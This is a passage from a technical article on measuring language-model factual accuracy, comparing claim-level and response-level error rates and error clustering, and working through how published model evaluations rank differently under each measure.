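A model that does well on one task may not do well on another. Song and colleagues ranked 16 models on six tasks and compared the rankings using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones. The values ranged from 0.39 to 0.82. At 0.39, about 70% of model pairs are in the same order on both tasks, compared with 50% expected by chance. Mistral 7B, a small model, had the highest score on chatbot prompts, 54.8 to GPT-4o's 51.5, but scored 30.0 on biographies, where GPT-4o scored 56.7. These are F1@K scores,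 so differences in how much the models wrote may explain part of the disagreement. Still, these results are a reason not to treat a claim error rate from biographies as a general property of a model.

### When one mistake makes many claims false

Claims in the same answer often depend on each other. Suppose a user asks who painted *Olympia*, and a model answers:

> Claude Monet painted *Olympia*. He was born in 1840. He spent his last decades at Giverny.

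Édouard Manet painted *Olympia*, so the first claim is false. The other two are true of Monet but not of Manet. If the extractor replaces "he" with "Claude Monet", the claim error rate is 33%. If it replaces "he" with "the painter of *Olympia*", all three claims are false and the rate is 100%. How the extractor makes claims stand alone therefore determines whether one wrong identity counts as one error or several.

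VeriScore doesn't check whether a claim is relevant to the question, so it could accept the two true claims about Monet. But FActScore's annotators could label them irrelevant, which counts against the model.

FActScore's labels also give a rough idea of how common such errors are. Min, Krishna and colleagues report that irrelevant claims either depend on an earlier unsupported claim or are unrelated to the prompt, and that unrelated claims were rare for InstructGPT and ChatGPT. Irrelevant claims made up 24% of InstructGPT's failed claims and 23% of ChatGPT's, so nearly a quarter of the errors in these biographies followed from an earlier error. The share could be higher, because annotators may have labeled other dependent claims as unsupported.

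An extractor can also make claims dependent on each other by repeating a detail across them. Liu and colleagues use a short text that places France in Europe and gives its population as 64.5 million in 2026, excluding overseas departments. RefChecker extracts four claims from it, three of which contain the population figure. VeriScore extracts two claims, and TriQua produces four scored units, only one of which contains the figure. The table shows what would happen if a single detail were wrong.

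| Method | Population figure wrong | Year wrong |
|---|---|---|
| RefChecker | 3/4 = 75% | 1/4 = 25% |
| VeriScore | 1/2 = 50% | 1/2 = 50% |
| TriQua | 1/4 = 25% | 1/4 = 25% |

Removing duplicates helps with exact repeats. In another of Liu and colleagues' examples, a sentence says that Ronaldo played for Corinthians and won two competitions there. TriQua attaches "played for Corinthians" to both wins, which gives four units for three pieces of information, so it counts the repeated unit once. Removing duplicates wouldn't help with the Monet answer, because its dependent claims contain different information.

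An evaluator who counts root errors has to choose a denominator. Suppose a biography makes 20 claims. It gives the wrong profession, and nine later claims describe a career the person never had. The claim error rate is 10/20, or 50%. Counting only the root error gives 1/20, or 5%, and also removing the nine dependent claims from the denominator gives 1/11, or 9%. The 50% figure measures how much of the biography is false, while 9% is a better estimate of how often the model makes a new mistake when it isn't building on an old one.

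Dependence between errors in the same response also makes a claim error rate less precise than it would be with the same number of independent claims. Suppose a test set has 100 responses with 30 claims each, and 10% of the claims are false. If errors were independent, the standard error of the rate would be 0.55 percentage points. If errors in the same response have a correlation of 0.1, the variance is multiplied by 1 + (30 − 1) × 0.1 = 3.9, and the standard error is about 1.1 points. The 3,000 claims then provide as much information as about 770 independent ones. Adding responses reduces this uncertainty much faster than extracting more claims from the same responses.

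### The case for and against claims

The main argument for measuring errors per claim is that it separates true content from false content in the same sentence. In the FActScore study, ChatGPT's biographies had 4.4 claims per sentence, and 40% of the sentences mixed supported and unsupported claims. A sentence error rate counts each of these mixed sentences as entirely wrong. Claims also seem to be a better unit for detecting errors. *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) tested methods that flag likely errors by generating several answers to the same prompt and looking for inconsistencies. Scoring claims generally worked better than scoring sentences.

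The claim error rate gives every claim the same weight. FActScore explicitly assumes this, and *OpenFActScore* (2025), an open-source version, keeps the assumption. If an answer about a drug makes 20 claims and gets one wrong, its claim error rate is 5% whether the mistake is the year of the drug's approval or the maximum dose. *All Claims Are Equal, but Some Claims Are More Equal Than Others* (2025) proposes metrics that take importance into account. Weighting would let a wrong dose count for more than a wrong year, but someone has to decide how much more, and that depends on who is reading.

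The claim error rate also does not count what an answer leaves out. Min, Krishna and colleagues show a biography of Mary I of England that has high factual precision. It describes her exclusion from the line of succession but never explains how she returned to it and became queen. A model can also get a low claim error rate by saying little or by declining difficult prompts. They therefore recommend reporting the FActScore with the share of prompts the model declined and the average number of claims per response. In their larger test, that average was 61 for GPT-4 and 17 for Alpaca 65B.

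## Responses with at least one error

The response error rate counts a response as wrong if it contains at least one error, so one false claim among 60 has the same effect as 60 false claims. The measure suits texts that fail if any part is wrong, such as a proof or a dosing schedule. It also takes fairly little work, because a checker can stop at the first error.

A single label for each response can also be used to train an error detector, without marking where the errors are. *Max-pooling Network Revisited* (Fujikawa and Sato, 2026) does this with a detector that keeps the highest value of each feature across the response. An error may affect only a few tokens, so averaging over all tokens would dilute the evidence.

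### How the rate rises with the number of claims

Suppose each claim in a response has the same probability *p* of being false, and the errors are independent, meaning that one false claim doesn't change the chance of another. Each claim is true with probability 1 − *p*, two claims are both true with probability (1 − *p*)², and all *n* claims are true with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. Therefore:

Response error rate = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

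| Claim error rate | 5 claims | 20 claims | 100 claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4.9% | 18.2% | 63.4% |
| 5% | 22.6% | 64.2% | 99.4% |
| 10% | 41.0% | 87.8% | 99.997% |

When *n* × *p* (the number of claims per response times the claim error rate) is small, the response error rate is close to *n* × *p*. As responses get longer, it approaches 100% and no longer distinguishes good systems from bad ones. With 100 claims per response, a system with a claim error rate of 5% has a response error rate of 99.4%, and a system with a claim error rate of 10% has one of 99.997%. In a test of 100 responses, even the better system would usually produce at most one error-free response. The gap between these two systems is largest at 13 claims per response, where their response error rates are 49% and 75%.

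Under the same formula, a system can keep its response error rate at 10% only if its claim error rate is at most 2.1% for responses with 5 claims, 0.5% for 20 claims, and 0.1% for 100.

Responses in real test sets vary in length, and putting the average length into the formula overstates the response error rate. Suppose the claim error rate is 5%, and half the responses have 5 claims while the other half have 35. The two halves have response error rates of 23% and 83%, which average 53%. The formula gives 64% for the average length of 20 claims.

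### When errors cluster in a few responses

Errors are often not independent. Suppose ten responses contain ten claims each, and 10% of the claims are false. The table shows four ways to distribute the false claims among the responses.

| Distribution of false claims | Claim error rate | Response error rate | Intraclass correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| One in each response | 10% | 100% | −0.11 |
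| Independent (average result) | 10% | 65% | 0 |
| Five in each of two responses | 10% | 20% | 0.38 |
| All ten in one response | 10% | 10% | 1 |

If every response has *n* claims, the response error rate is between the claim error rate and *n* times the claim error rate. Here, those limits are 10% and 100%.

The *intraclass correlation* measures how strongly errors cluster. It is the correlation between errors in two claims from the same response:

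Intraclass correlation = (*p*₂ − *p*²) / (*p* × (1 − *p*))

Here *p*₂ is the probability that two claims picked at random from the same response are both false. In the third row of the table, a random response is bad with probability 2/10, and two random claims from a bad response are both false with probability 5/10 × 4/9. This gives *p*₂ = 0.044 and a correlation of (0.044 − 0.01) / 0.09 = 0.38.

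Errors cluster partly because one error can make later claims false, as in the answer that names the wrong painter of *Olympia*, and partly because some prompts are harder than others. Suppose each response has 20 claims, half the prompts are easy and half are hard, and a model gets 1% of claims wrong on easy prompts and 20% on hard ones. Its claim error rate is 10.5%. Its response error rate is 18% on easy prompts and 99% on hard ones, or 59% overall. Applying the formula for independent errors to the 10.5% claim error rate gives 89%.

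Even a weak correlation between errors in the same response has a large effect on the share of long responses with at least one error. The next table assumes an intraclass correlation of 0.1, with error probabilities that vary between responses according to a beta distribution, a common model for proportions.

| Claim error rate | 5 claims | 20 claims | 100 claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4.1% | 10.3% | 20.5% |
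| 5% | 19.1% | 42.5% | 68.6% |
| 10% | 35.3% | 67.5% | 90.3% |

With 100 claims and this clustering, the response error rates of the systems with claim error rates of 5% and 10% differ by 22 percentage points, compared with less than 1 point when errors are independent. Clustering therefore makes the response error rate more useful for long responses, but also a poor guide to the number of errors.

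In some data, errors show little clustering. *HalluTruthQA-4K*, the collection of Arabic responses, averages 0.605 errors per response. If those errors were scattered at random, about 45.4% of the responses would contain at least one (1 − *e*^−0.605), but the actual figure is 44.7%. However, annotators marked errors as spans, and a span can cover several false claims, so a count of claims might show more clustering.

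### Confidence intervals for clustered claims

A *standard error* is the typical size of the random error in a measured rate, and a 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors either side of the rate. To calculate the standard error, the evaluator has to decide what the sample consists of. Evaluators sample prompts rather than individual claims, so repeating the test with new prompts would replace whole responses and all the claims in them.

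Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends *clustered standard errors* for tests whose questions come in related groups. The same method works for claims grouped into responses. If response *r* has *C*ᵣ claims, of which *F*ᵣ are false, and the test set has *C* claims in total with a claim error rate of *p*, then:

Standard error = √( Σ (*F*ᵣ − *p* × *C*ᵣ)² ) / *C*

In the test set with five false claims in each of two responses, the claim error rate is 10%, so we would expect one false claim in each response. The two bad responses have four more than expected and the other eight have one fewer. The standard error is √(2 × 4² + 8 × 1²) / 100, or 6.3 percentage points. Treating the 100 claims as independent gives a standard error of √(0.1 × 0.9 / 100), or 3.0 points. Ten responses are too few for a reliable interval, but the calculation is the same for larger samples.

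Miller applied clustered standard errors to three tests, using Anthropic models.

| Test | Questions | Groups | Standard error if independent | Clustered standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 9,622 | 588 passages | 0.44 | 1.34 |
| RACE-H | 3,498 | 1,045 passages | 0.46 | 0.51 |
| MGSM | 2,500 | 250 math problems | 0.86 | 1.62 |

The clustered standard error for DROP is three times as large as the unclustered one, so its 9,622 questions are about as informative as 1,000 independent ones. MGSM gives each math problem in ten languages, and its figures imply an intraclass correlation of about 0.28. The adjustment for RACE-H is small. An evaluator can't know in advance how much clustering matters, so they have to calculate it.

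Several responses to the same prompt aren't independent either, so an evaluator who generates more than one should group the claims by prompt. Extra responses per prompt reduce the standard error only up to a point, while new prompts can reduce it without limit. In Miller's example, where question difficulty is uniformly distributed, answering each question twice cuts the variance by a third and answering it four times cuts it by half, but no number of repeats can cut it by more than two-thirds.

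Repeated attempts at longer tasks also tend to have similar outcomes. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, has published results for AI agents that attempted the same tasks many times. According to Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, all attempts had the same outcome in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% expected if attempts were independent. Zhao computes confidence intervals by resampling whole families of related tasks, not individual attempts. *evalci* (2026) introduces a Python library that uses decades-old methods for such calculations, so evaluators no longer need to write them themselves.

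When two systems answer the same prompts, Miller recommends calculating the difference in score on each prompt and then the standard error of those differences. This removes much of the variation caused by prompt difficulty. In one of Miller's examples, the two systems' scores have a correlation of 0.5, and pairing them cuts the variance of the difference by a third. Under those conditions, an evaluator needs about 970 independent prompts to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 3 percentage points.

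The standard error of the response error rate needs no adjustment for multiple claims within a response, because each response counts as one case. With one response to each of *R* unrelated prompts and a response error rate of *r*, the standard error is √(*r* × (1 − *r*) / *R*). For 400 responses and a rate of 50%, it is 2.5 percentage points.

### LeCun's compounding-error argument

AI researcher Yann LeCun uses the same formula, with tokens in place of claims, to argue that language models can't write long texts reliably. In a Lex Fridman Podcast interview (*Transcript for Yann Lecun*), he argues that every token has some probability of taking the answer outside the set of reasonable answers. If that probability is *e* and errors are independent, an answer of *n* tokens stays within the set with probability (1 − *e*)^*n*, which falls exponentially with *n*. LeCun called the problem "not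 fixable (without a major redesign)" in his slides for a September 2025 seminar, according to PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*.

Miranda (2026) calculates in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument* that the probability of a correct answer halves every 70 tokens if the error probability per token is 1%, and every 700 tokens if it is 0.1%. Miranda accepts the algebra but questions its three premises: that the error probability is constant, that errors are independent, and that a model can't recover from an error. LeCun also calls independence "a very strong assumption".

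The argument also depends on what counts as failure. A wrong date makes a biography incorrect but not nonsensical, so the response error rate can be near 100% even when the answers are almost entirely true. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) allows for this by counting an output as a success if it is within a chosen tolerance of the reference.

#### Is the error probability constant?

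Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025) argue in *Beyond Exponential Decay* that most tokens carry almost no risk of error because grammar and earlier text largely determine them. They attribute the risk to "key tokens", such as those that state facts, and estimate that these make up 5–10% of the text. Suppose a 1,000-token answer has 90 key tokens, each with a 1% probability of error, and the other tokens are never wrong. The probability that the answer is error-free is 0.99^90, or 40%. If all 1,000 tokens had a 1% probability of error, it would be 0.004%.

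This makes the decline much slower, but it is still exponential if key tokens remain 9% of the text. Arbuzov and colleagues avoid exponential decline by assuming that the number of key tokens grows more slowly than the text, or stops growing. They acknowledge that nobody has yet measured their model's quantities together on one test. Their assumption is plausible for a long proof of a single result, but less so for an encyclopedia article that adds new facts in every paragraph.

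Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, measured error probabilities directly. They gave models a dictionary that assigned a number to each word. At every turn, the model received one word and had to add its number to a running total. Most models were nearly perfect on the first turn, but even for the best one in this experiment, Qwen3-32B, the chance of having made no errors fell below 50% within 15 turns. Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the task went on. For these models, then, the error probability rose instead of staying constant, which makes long outputs harder to complete without an error.

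Researchers have had a similar dispute about AI agents. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), Toby Ord proposed that an agent has a constant *hazard rate*, meaning that if it hasn't failed yet, its chance of failing in the next minute of a task is always the same. Task length is measured as the time a human would need. If the hazard rate is constant, the tasks that an agent completes 80% of the time are about a third as long as those it completes 50% of the time. According to Zhao, Ord concluded in 2026 that the hazard rate falls during a task.

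Zhao points out that a mix of easy and hard tasks can produce the same pattern. In the earlier example with easy and hard prompts, the first claim is false 10.5% of the time. Of the responses still error-free after 20 claims, 99% answer easy prompts, so their next claim is false only 1.3% of the time. The error probability seems to fall by seven-eighths, although it doesn't change for any individual prompt.

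Repeated attempts can distinguish between these explanations. If the hazard rate is constant, two attempts at a one-hour task carry the same total risk as one attempt at a two-hour task of similar difficulty. Zhao made this comparison with METR's data and found no evidence that the hazard rate falls within tasks. For five leading models in an older release of the data, the results were evidence against a constant or falling rate. In a newer release, the result depended on how METR had obtained the human task times. These findings rest on assumptions that can't be verified from the data, including that tasks of different lengths have the same spread of difficulty.

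#### Are errors independent?

Sinha and colleagues also tested whether a model's earlier errors cause later ones. They replaced a model's earlier answers with artificial ones and varied how many were wrong. The more errors the history contained, the less accurate the model was at turn 100. The largest models were nearly perfect at turn 100 after a correct history, but errors in the history still made them less accurate.

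When each error makes later errors more likely, responses contain more errors on average, but the response error rate doesn't change, because the first error has already made the response wrong. That rate depends only on how likely an error is at each step when all earlier steps are correct. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) gives a simple model of this effect but doesn't fit it to data. Suppose the chance of an error at each step is 1% with no earlier errors, and each earlier error adds one percentage point. A 100-step response then has 1.7 errors on average instead of 1, but the probability that it contains at least one error is still 63%. An evaluator who put the average error rate of 1.7% per step into the formula for independent errors would overestimate this probability at 82%.

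#### Can a model recover?

Sinha and colleagues found that *thinking models*, which write out their reasoning before answering, were no less accurate after a history full of errors and could carry out many more steps. In a single turn, GPT-5 could add 2,176 numbers with at least 80% accuracy, and Claude 4 Sonnet could add 432. If errors were independent and permanent, GPT-5's result would imply an error probability of about 1 in 10,000 per step. Under the same assumptions, an error probability of 1% per step would have given it about a 3 in 10 billion chance of getting the sum right. The experiment doesn't show how much of GPT-5's accuracy came from avoiding errors and how much from correcting them.

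Even a small chance of recovery changes the long-run result. Suppose a correct solution goes wrong at each step with probability *ε*, and a wrong one returns to the right track with probability *c*. Over many steps, the probability of being right approaches *c* / (*c* + *ε*), the value at which errors and recoveries are equally frequent. If *ε* is 1% and *c* is 9%, this value is 90%. *Faith and Fate* (2023) derives it as an upper bound for models whose chance of recovery is at most *c*. Miranda proposes testing a model with recovery on systems that include a verifier, such as the proof checker Lean, which can reject a wrong step so that the language model tries again.

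Recovering from an error matters most when only the final result counts, as in a sum or a proof. In a biography, a false claim usually remains in the text even if everything after it is true. A model can still avoid publishing the error by checking a draft first.

### Removing claims until the response is error-free

Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, introduced a method that deletes uncertain claims from a response so that the remaining response is error-free with a chosen probability. A language model splits the response into claims and gives each a confidence score. One effective score is the number of times the claim appears in five other responses to the same prompt. The method deletes every claim that scores below a cutoff and merges the rest into a new response.

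The cutoff comes from a calibration set of responses whose claims people have checked. For each response, the evaluator finds the lowest cutoff that removes all the false claims. With 50 calibration responses and a target of 80%, the method uses the 41st-lowest of the 50 cutoffs. The cutoff needed for a new response is equally likely to fall in any of the 51 positions among the others, so the chosen cutoff has at least a 41/51 (80.4%) chance of being high enough.

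This guarantee requires the new prompts to be *exchangeable* with the calibration prompts, or roughly, to come from the same source. A cutoff calibrated on biographies of famous people has no guarantee for biographies of obscure people. The guarantee also holds only on average over prompts and calibration sets. When Mohri and Hashimoto calibrated on 25 responses and tested on 25 others, the share of error-free responses had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points across splits.

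They tested the method on GPT-4 with 50 prompts for each of three tasks. The figures are approximate.

| Task | Error-free before | Error-free after | Claims removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies | 25–30% | 80% | 50% |
| Questions from Google searches | 78% | 93% | 25% |
| Math problems | 75% | 90% | 10% |

The loss is greatest for biographies, where GPT-4 made the most errors. Its original text about Zamfir Ralli-Arbore, a Romanian political activist, described him as a party member, a campaigner for union with Romania and a historian. The filtered version kept only the dates of his birth and death, the region and his occupation as a political activist. In another example, a prompt about "John Estes" produced a list of four people with that name, and filtering left only a blues musician. The new response was accurate but no longer showed that the name was ambiguous.

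Longer responses need stricter filtering. If errors among the remaining claims are independent, a 10-claim response has an 80% chance of being error-free when 2.2% of claims are false. For a 100-claim response to have the same chance, the claim error rate must be 0.2%. The guarantee doesn't limit how much the method deletes, and an empty response counts as error-free.

An evaluator can relax the target so that only a chosen share of the claims must be true. Mohri and Hashimoto derived a guarantee for this too, but found it gave only small gains. Better confidence scores could help more, since they would let the method remove false claims while losing fewer true ones. Bouchard and colleagues compared many such scores and found that a simple one, based on whether other responses to the same prompt support the claim, matched or outperformed more complex ones.

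Deleting claims can also break an argument. If a solution derives *x* = 4 and concludes that *x*² = 16, a filter might remove the first statement and keep the second, leaving a true conclusion without its justification. *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (2025) extends the method so that the remaining claims must be coherent as well as true.

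## Why the same systems rank differently under each rate

Suppose three systems answer the same prompts, and each error makes exactly one claim false. The table gives each system's averages and the resulting error rates.

| | System A | System B | System C | Best | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per response | 250 | 1,000 | 240 | | |
| Claims per response | 10 | 16 | 20 | | |
| Errors per response | 1.0 | 1.44 | 1.2 | A | B |
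| Errors per 1,000 tokens | 4.0 | 1.44 | 5.0 | B | C |
| Claim error rate | 10% | 9% | 6% | C | A |

Each system is best by one rate and worst by another. Comparing each pair by which system wins on more rates doesn't produce a ranking, because B beats A on two of the three, A beats C on two, and C beats B on two.

### How the rates are related

The number of errors per response is *E*/*R*, which equals *C*/*R* times *E*/*C*. Error density can be split in the same way, so the claim error rate is a factor in both:

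Errors per response = claims per response × claim error rate

Error density = claim density × claim error rate

System C makes 20 claims per response, and 6% of them are wrong, which gives 1.2 errors per response. It makes 83 claims per 1,000 tokens, so the same 6% rate gives about 5 errors per 1,000 tokens. System B has the lowest error density, even though its claim error rate is 9%, because it makes only 16 claims per 1,000 tokens.

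Two rates must rank a pair of systems the same way if the factor that separates them is equal for both systems.

| If two systems have equal | These rates rank them the same way |
|---|---|
| Claims per response | Claim error rate and errors per response |
| Claim density | Claim error rate and error density |
| Tokens per response | Error density and errors per response |

If any two of these quantities are equal, the third is too, and all three rates agree. Rates can also agree without exact equality. For example, a system with a lower claim error rate also has fewer errors per response if it makes no more claims than the other system.

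The ranking reverses when the more accurate system makes enough extra claims to cancel its advantage. If system 1 has the lower claim error rate, it still has more errors per response when:

*n*₁ / *n*₂ > *p*₂ / *p*₁

Here *n* is the number of claims per response and *p* is the claim error rate. System C's claim error rate is 6% and A's is 10%, so C has more errors per response than A if it makes more than 1.67 times as many claims. That threshold is 16.7 claims, and C makes 20, so C has more errors per response.

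Two systems can be ranked in only two orders, so at least two of the three rates must give the same order for any pair, ignoring ties. The three rates can each have a different winner only when at least three systems are compared.

The response error rate can produce yet another ranking because it also depends on how errors cluster. If errors are independent and every response has the average number of claims, A, B and C have response error rates of 65%, 78% and 71%, the same order as their errors per response. But if each of C's responses with errors contains exactly three, only 40% of its responses contain an error. C could then have the lowest response error rate while making more errors per response than A.

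### o3 and GPT-4o

OpenAI's tests of GPT-5 on typical ChatGPT prompts show a small reversal of this kind. OpenAI charted three quantities for four models. The table's last column is an estimate from the other figures, assuming that every claim was either correct or incorrect and that OpenAI pooled the claims from all responses.

| Model | Claims with an error | Responses with a major error | Correct claims per response | Incorrect claims per response (estimate) |
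|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking | 4.5% | 4.8% | 7.2 | 0.34 |
| gpt-5-main | 9.6% | 11.6% | 5.9 | 0.63 |
| OpenAI o3 | 12.7% | 22.0% | 7.7 | 1.12 |
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 20.6% | 6.8 | 1.01 |

The two GPT-5 models come first and second by every error measure. But o3 has a slightly lower error rate than GPT-4o per claim and a slightly higher one per response. o3 made about 8.8 claims per response, compared with 7.8 for GPT-4o, so each of its responses had more chances to contain an error.

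The response-level rate counts only major errors, so o3 may also have done worse per response because more of its errors were major. If major errors are independent, the at-least-one-error formula gives a rough estimate that 2.8% of o3's claims contained a major error, based on its response error rate of 22.0% and 8.8 claims per response. The same calculation gives 2.9% for GPT-4o. By this estimate, o3 was no worse per claim even on major errors, and its extra claims are enough to explain the reversal.

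The reversal may also be due to chance, since the models differ by only 0.2 percentage points per claim and 1.4 points per response, and the chart has no confidence intervals. With separate random samples for the two models, the 1.4-point gap would be statistically significant at the 5% level only with about 6,600 responses per model, and the 0.2-point gap only with more than 200,000 independent claims per model. Testing both models on the same prompts reduces the required sample sizes, but o3 and GPT-4o are best treated as tied on both measures.

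The improvements from the older models to GPT-5 are much larger, and their size also depends on which rate is used. OpenAI reports that gpt-5-main has a 26% lower claim error rate than GPT-4o and 44% fewer responses with a major error. Compared with o3, gpt-5-thinking has a 65% lower claim error rate and 78% fewer responses with a major error.

Two things probably make the response-level improvements larger. First, both GPT-5 models made about 15% fewer claims than the models they replaced. They also made fewer correct claims, with 5.9 per response for gpt-5-main compared with 6.8 for GPT-4o. Second, major errors seem to have fallen more than minor ones. By the same rough calculation, the share of claims with a major error fell by 36% from GPT-4o to gpt-5-main and by 77% from o3 to gpt-5-thinking.

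### When claims improve more than responses

OpenAI has reported the opposite pattern for later models. In its announcement of GPT-5.4, OpenAI compared it with GPT-5.2 on prompts where users had flagged factual errors. GPT-5.4's claims were 33% less likely to be false, but its responses were only 18% less likely to contain any errors.

The gap between the per-claim and per-response improvements was wider for the next model. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5's claims are "23% more likely to be factually correct" than GPT-5.4's, while its responses contain a factual error 3% less often. The prompts again came from conversations that users had flagged. OpenAI says the gap arises because GPT-5.5 tends to make more claims per response.

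If OpenAI used the same prompts and grader for both comparisons, we can multiply the results. GPT-5.5's claim error rate would be 48% lower than GPT-5.2's, and its response error rate would be 20% lower.

More claims are only part of the explanation, because the response error rate also saturates when most responses already contain an error. The formula for independent errors can separate the two effects, but the starting values here are assumptions because OpenAI's text gives neither the starting rates nor the number of claims.

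If GPT-5.4 made 10 claims per response and 10% of them were false, its response error rate would be 65.1%. Reducing the claim error rate by 23%, to 7.7%, with the same number of claims would lower the response error rate to 55.1%. That is a reduction of only 15%, because of saturation. For the response error rate to fall by only 3%, to 63.2%, the model would have to make about 12.5 claims per response at the lower claim error rate.

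With 12.5 claims, each response has an average of 0.96 errors, compared with 1.0 before. In this example, GPT-5.5 adds about 2.5 correct claims to each response and makes almost the same number of errors. Whether that is a 23% improvement or a 3% one depends on how valuable the extra claims are to the reader.

The number of added claims depends on the starting point. The next table keeps the claim error rates at 10% and 7.7% and varies the number of claims.

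| Claims per response before | Response error rate before | Reduction with no added claims | Claims per response needed for a 3% reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 41.0% | 19% | 6.3 |
| 10 | 65.1% | 15% | 12.5 |
| 20 | 87.8% | 9% | 23.9 |
| 38 | 98.2% | 3% | 38 |

If responses are short, the new model would have to make about a quarter more claims to explain the difference. At 38 claims per response, saturation alone explains it. The figures for GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.2 are easier to explain. If GPT-5.2 made 16 claims per response and 10% were false, reducing the claim error rate by 33% would reduce the response error rate by 18%, even if the number of claims stayed the same.

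The rankings may also differ because false claims cluster in the same responses. Suppose a model gives 100 responses of 10 claims each, and 50 of those responses contain two false claims. A new model corrects one of the two false claims in 23 responses. The claim error rate falls by 23%, from 10% to 7.7%, but the response error rate stays at 50% because every response that had an error still has at least one.

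The wording of the GPT-5.5 result is ambiguous. Taken literally, "23% more likely to be factually correct" means that GPT-5.5's share of correct claims was 1.23 times GPT-5.4's. Since that share can't exceed 100%, GPT-5.4 must have got at least about 19% of its claims wrong for this reading to hold, which is possible on prompts chosen for their difficulty.

A 23% increase in the share of correct claims would be a much larger improvement than a 23% decrease in the share of false ones. If GPT-5.4 got 70% of its claims right, GPT-5.5 would have gotten 86% right, and the claim error rate would have fallen from 30% to 14%. If GPT-5.4 made 10 claims per response, GPT-5.5 would have to make about 19 for the response error rate to fall by only 3%. OpenAI more likely meant that claims were 23% less likely to be false, which is how it phrased the GPT-5.4 result.

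### Error counts without a denominator

GPT-5.5 Instant, a faster model, became the default in ChatGPT in May 2026. OpenAI's announcement, *GPT‑5.5 Instant* (2026), reports that it made "52.5% fewer hallucinated claims" than GPT-5.3 Instant on high-stakes prompts in areas such as medicine, law and finance. On conversations that users had flagged, it reduced inaccurate claims by 37.3%.

"Fewer claims" is a count, and the announcement doesn't give the total number of claims. If GPT-5.3 Instant made 20 claims per response and two were false, a model that made 10 claims per response with one false would have 50% fewer hallucinated claims but the same 10% claim error rate. The new model may make fewer claims overall, since OpenAI also describes its answers as "tighter" and less verbose.

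OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) makes a change in length a less likely explanation. It measures both the percentage of claims with an error and the percentage of responses with at least one error. The 52.5% may therefore be a reduction in the claim error rate that the announcement describes loosely.

The same card gives response lengths for HealthBench, a separate test of answers to health questions. GPT-5.5 Instant's answers averaged 1,922 characters, 11% more than GPT-5.3 Instant's 1,724. On the version for clinicians, they were 21% longer. If answers to the high-stakes prompts were also about 11% longer, and the number of claims rose in proportion, 52.5% fewer false claims per response would mean a claim error rate about 57% lower. If the number of claims had instead fallen by 30%, the claim error rate would be only 32% lower.

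For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reports the response error rate on user-flagged conversations and how often the model repeats the specific error the user flagged. Neither is a claim error rate. The second measure counts at most one failure per conversation, however long the answer is. Adding claims on other subjects can't raise this rate, but a model can lower it by avoiding the subject of the original error.

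Without a claim error rate or the number of claims, a reader can't tell greater accuracy from shorter answers. HealthBench results again suggest that length changed little. On the main version, GPT-6 Astra's answers averaged 1,760 characters and those of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, averaged 1,764. HealthBench uses different prompts from the factuality test, so this is only indirect evidence about answer length on that test.

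### GPT and Gemini on questions about images

A larger set of reversals comes from multimodal models, which can take images as well as text. *Unified Hallucination Fuzzing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (Zhou, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 2,170 questions about images and calculated a response-level rate and a claim-level rate for each model.

| Model | Response-level rate | Claim-level rate |
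|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 25.8% | 49.4% |
| GPT-5 | 26.0% | 49.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 27.7% | 49.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 32.0% | 46.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 32.2% | 48.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 32.8% | 47.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 35.4% | 46.6% |

All three GPT models do better than all four Gemini models by the response-level rate but worse by the claim-level rate. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the Gemini models' longer responses, which are more likely to contain something that the response-level metric counts.

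The results by question type fit this explanation. The answer to a yes-or-no question usually makes one claim, so the two rates should be nearly equal, and they are (22.0% and 21.6% for GPT-5, 21.0% and 20.9% for Gemini 3 Pro). The disagreement comes from the 1,270 open-ended questions, where GPT-5 has a lower response-level rate than Gemini 3 Pro (28.8% versus 40.2%) but their claim-level rates are almost identical (68.4% and 68.3%).

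However, the denominator can't be the only cause, because the two metrics count different errors. Every model in the table has a response-level rate well below its claim-level rate. That would be impossible if both metrics counted the same errors, because a response with any false claims would add 1 to the response-level total and the share of its claims that are false, which is at most 1, to the claim-level total.

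The rankings differ because the two metrics detect errors differently. For open-ended questions, the response-level metric counts a response as wrong if it matches an entry on a list of known wrong answers, so it can miss an unusual mistake. The claim-level metric counts every claim that the evidence contradicts or doesn't support, so it can count a true claim as an error if the evidence doesn't cover it.

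The claim-level differences are also small. With 2,170 questions, the standard error of each rate is at most about 1.1 percentage points, and GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro are only 0.3 points apart overall. The GPT models are clearly ahead on the response-level metric, but the two families are nearly tied on the claim-level metric.

The choice of grader can also change how models rank. Of two open models, the older Qwen2.5-VL-7B is better than Qwen3-VL-8B by the response-level error rate (29.8% to 32.7%) but worse by the claim-level rate (50.1% to 45.6%). Zhou and colleagues also calculated a second claim-level metric, in which GPT-based graders extract and score the claims, and by that metric the older model is better again (45.5% to 47.7%). Both claim-level metrics use the same denominator, so the extraction and grading of claims must have changed the ranking.

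Human judgments agreed with the response-level metric 74% of the time and with the first claim-level metric 64% of the time. This is some evidence for the response-level ranking, but a judgment about a whole response is naturally more likely to agree with a metric that also gives one verdict per response. Zhou and colleagues' per-model human results also include no GPT models, so they can't settle how GPT models compare with Gemini.

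### Pooled and per-response averages

Two evaluators can use claims as the unit of analysis, agree on every verdict, and still report different claim error rates.

| | Claims | False claims | Claim error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
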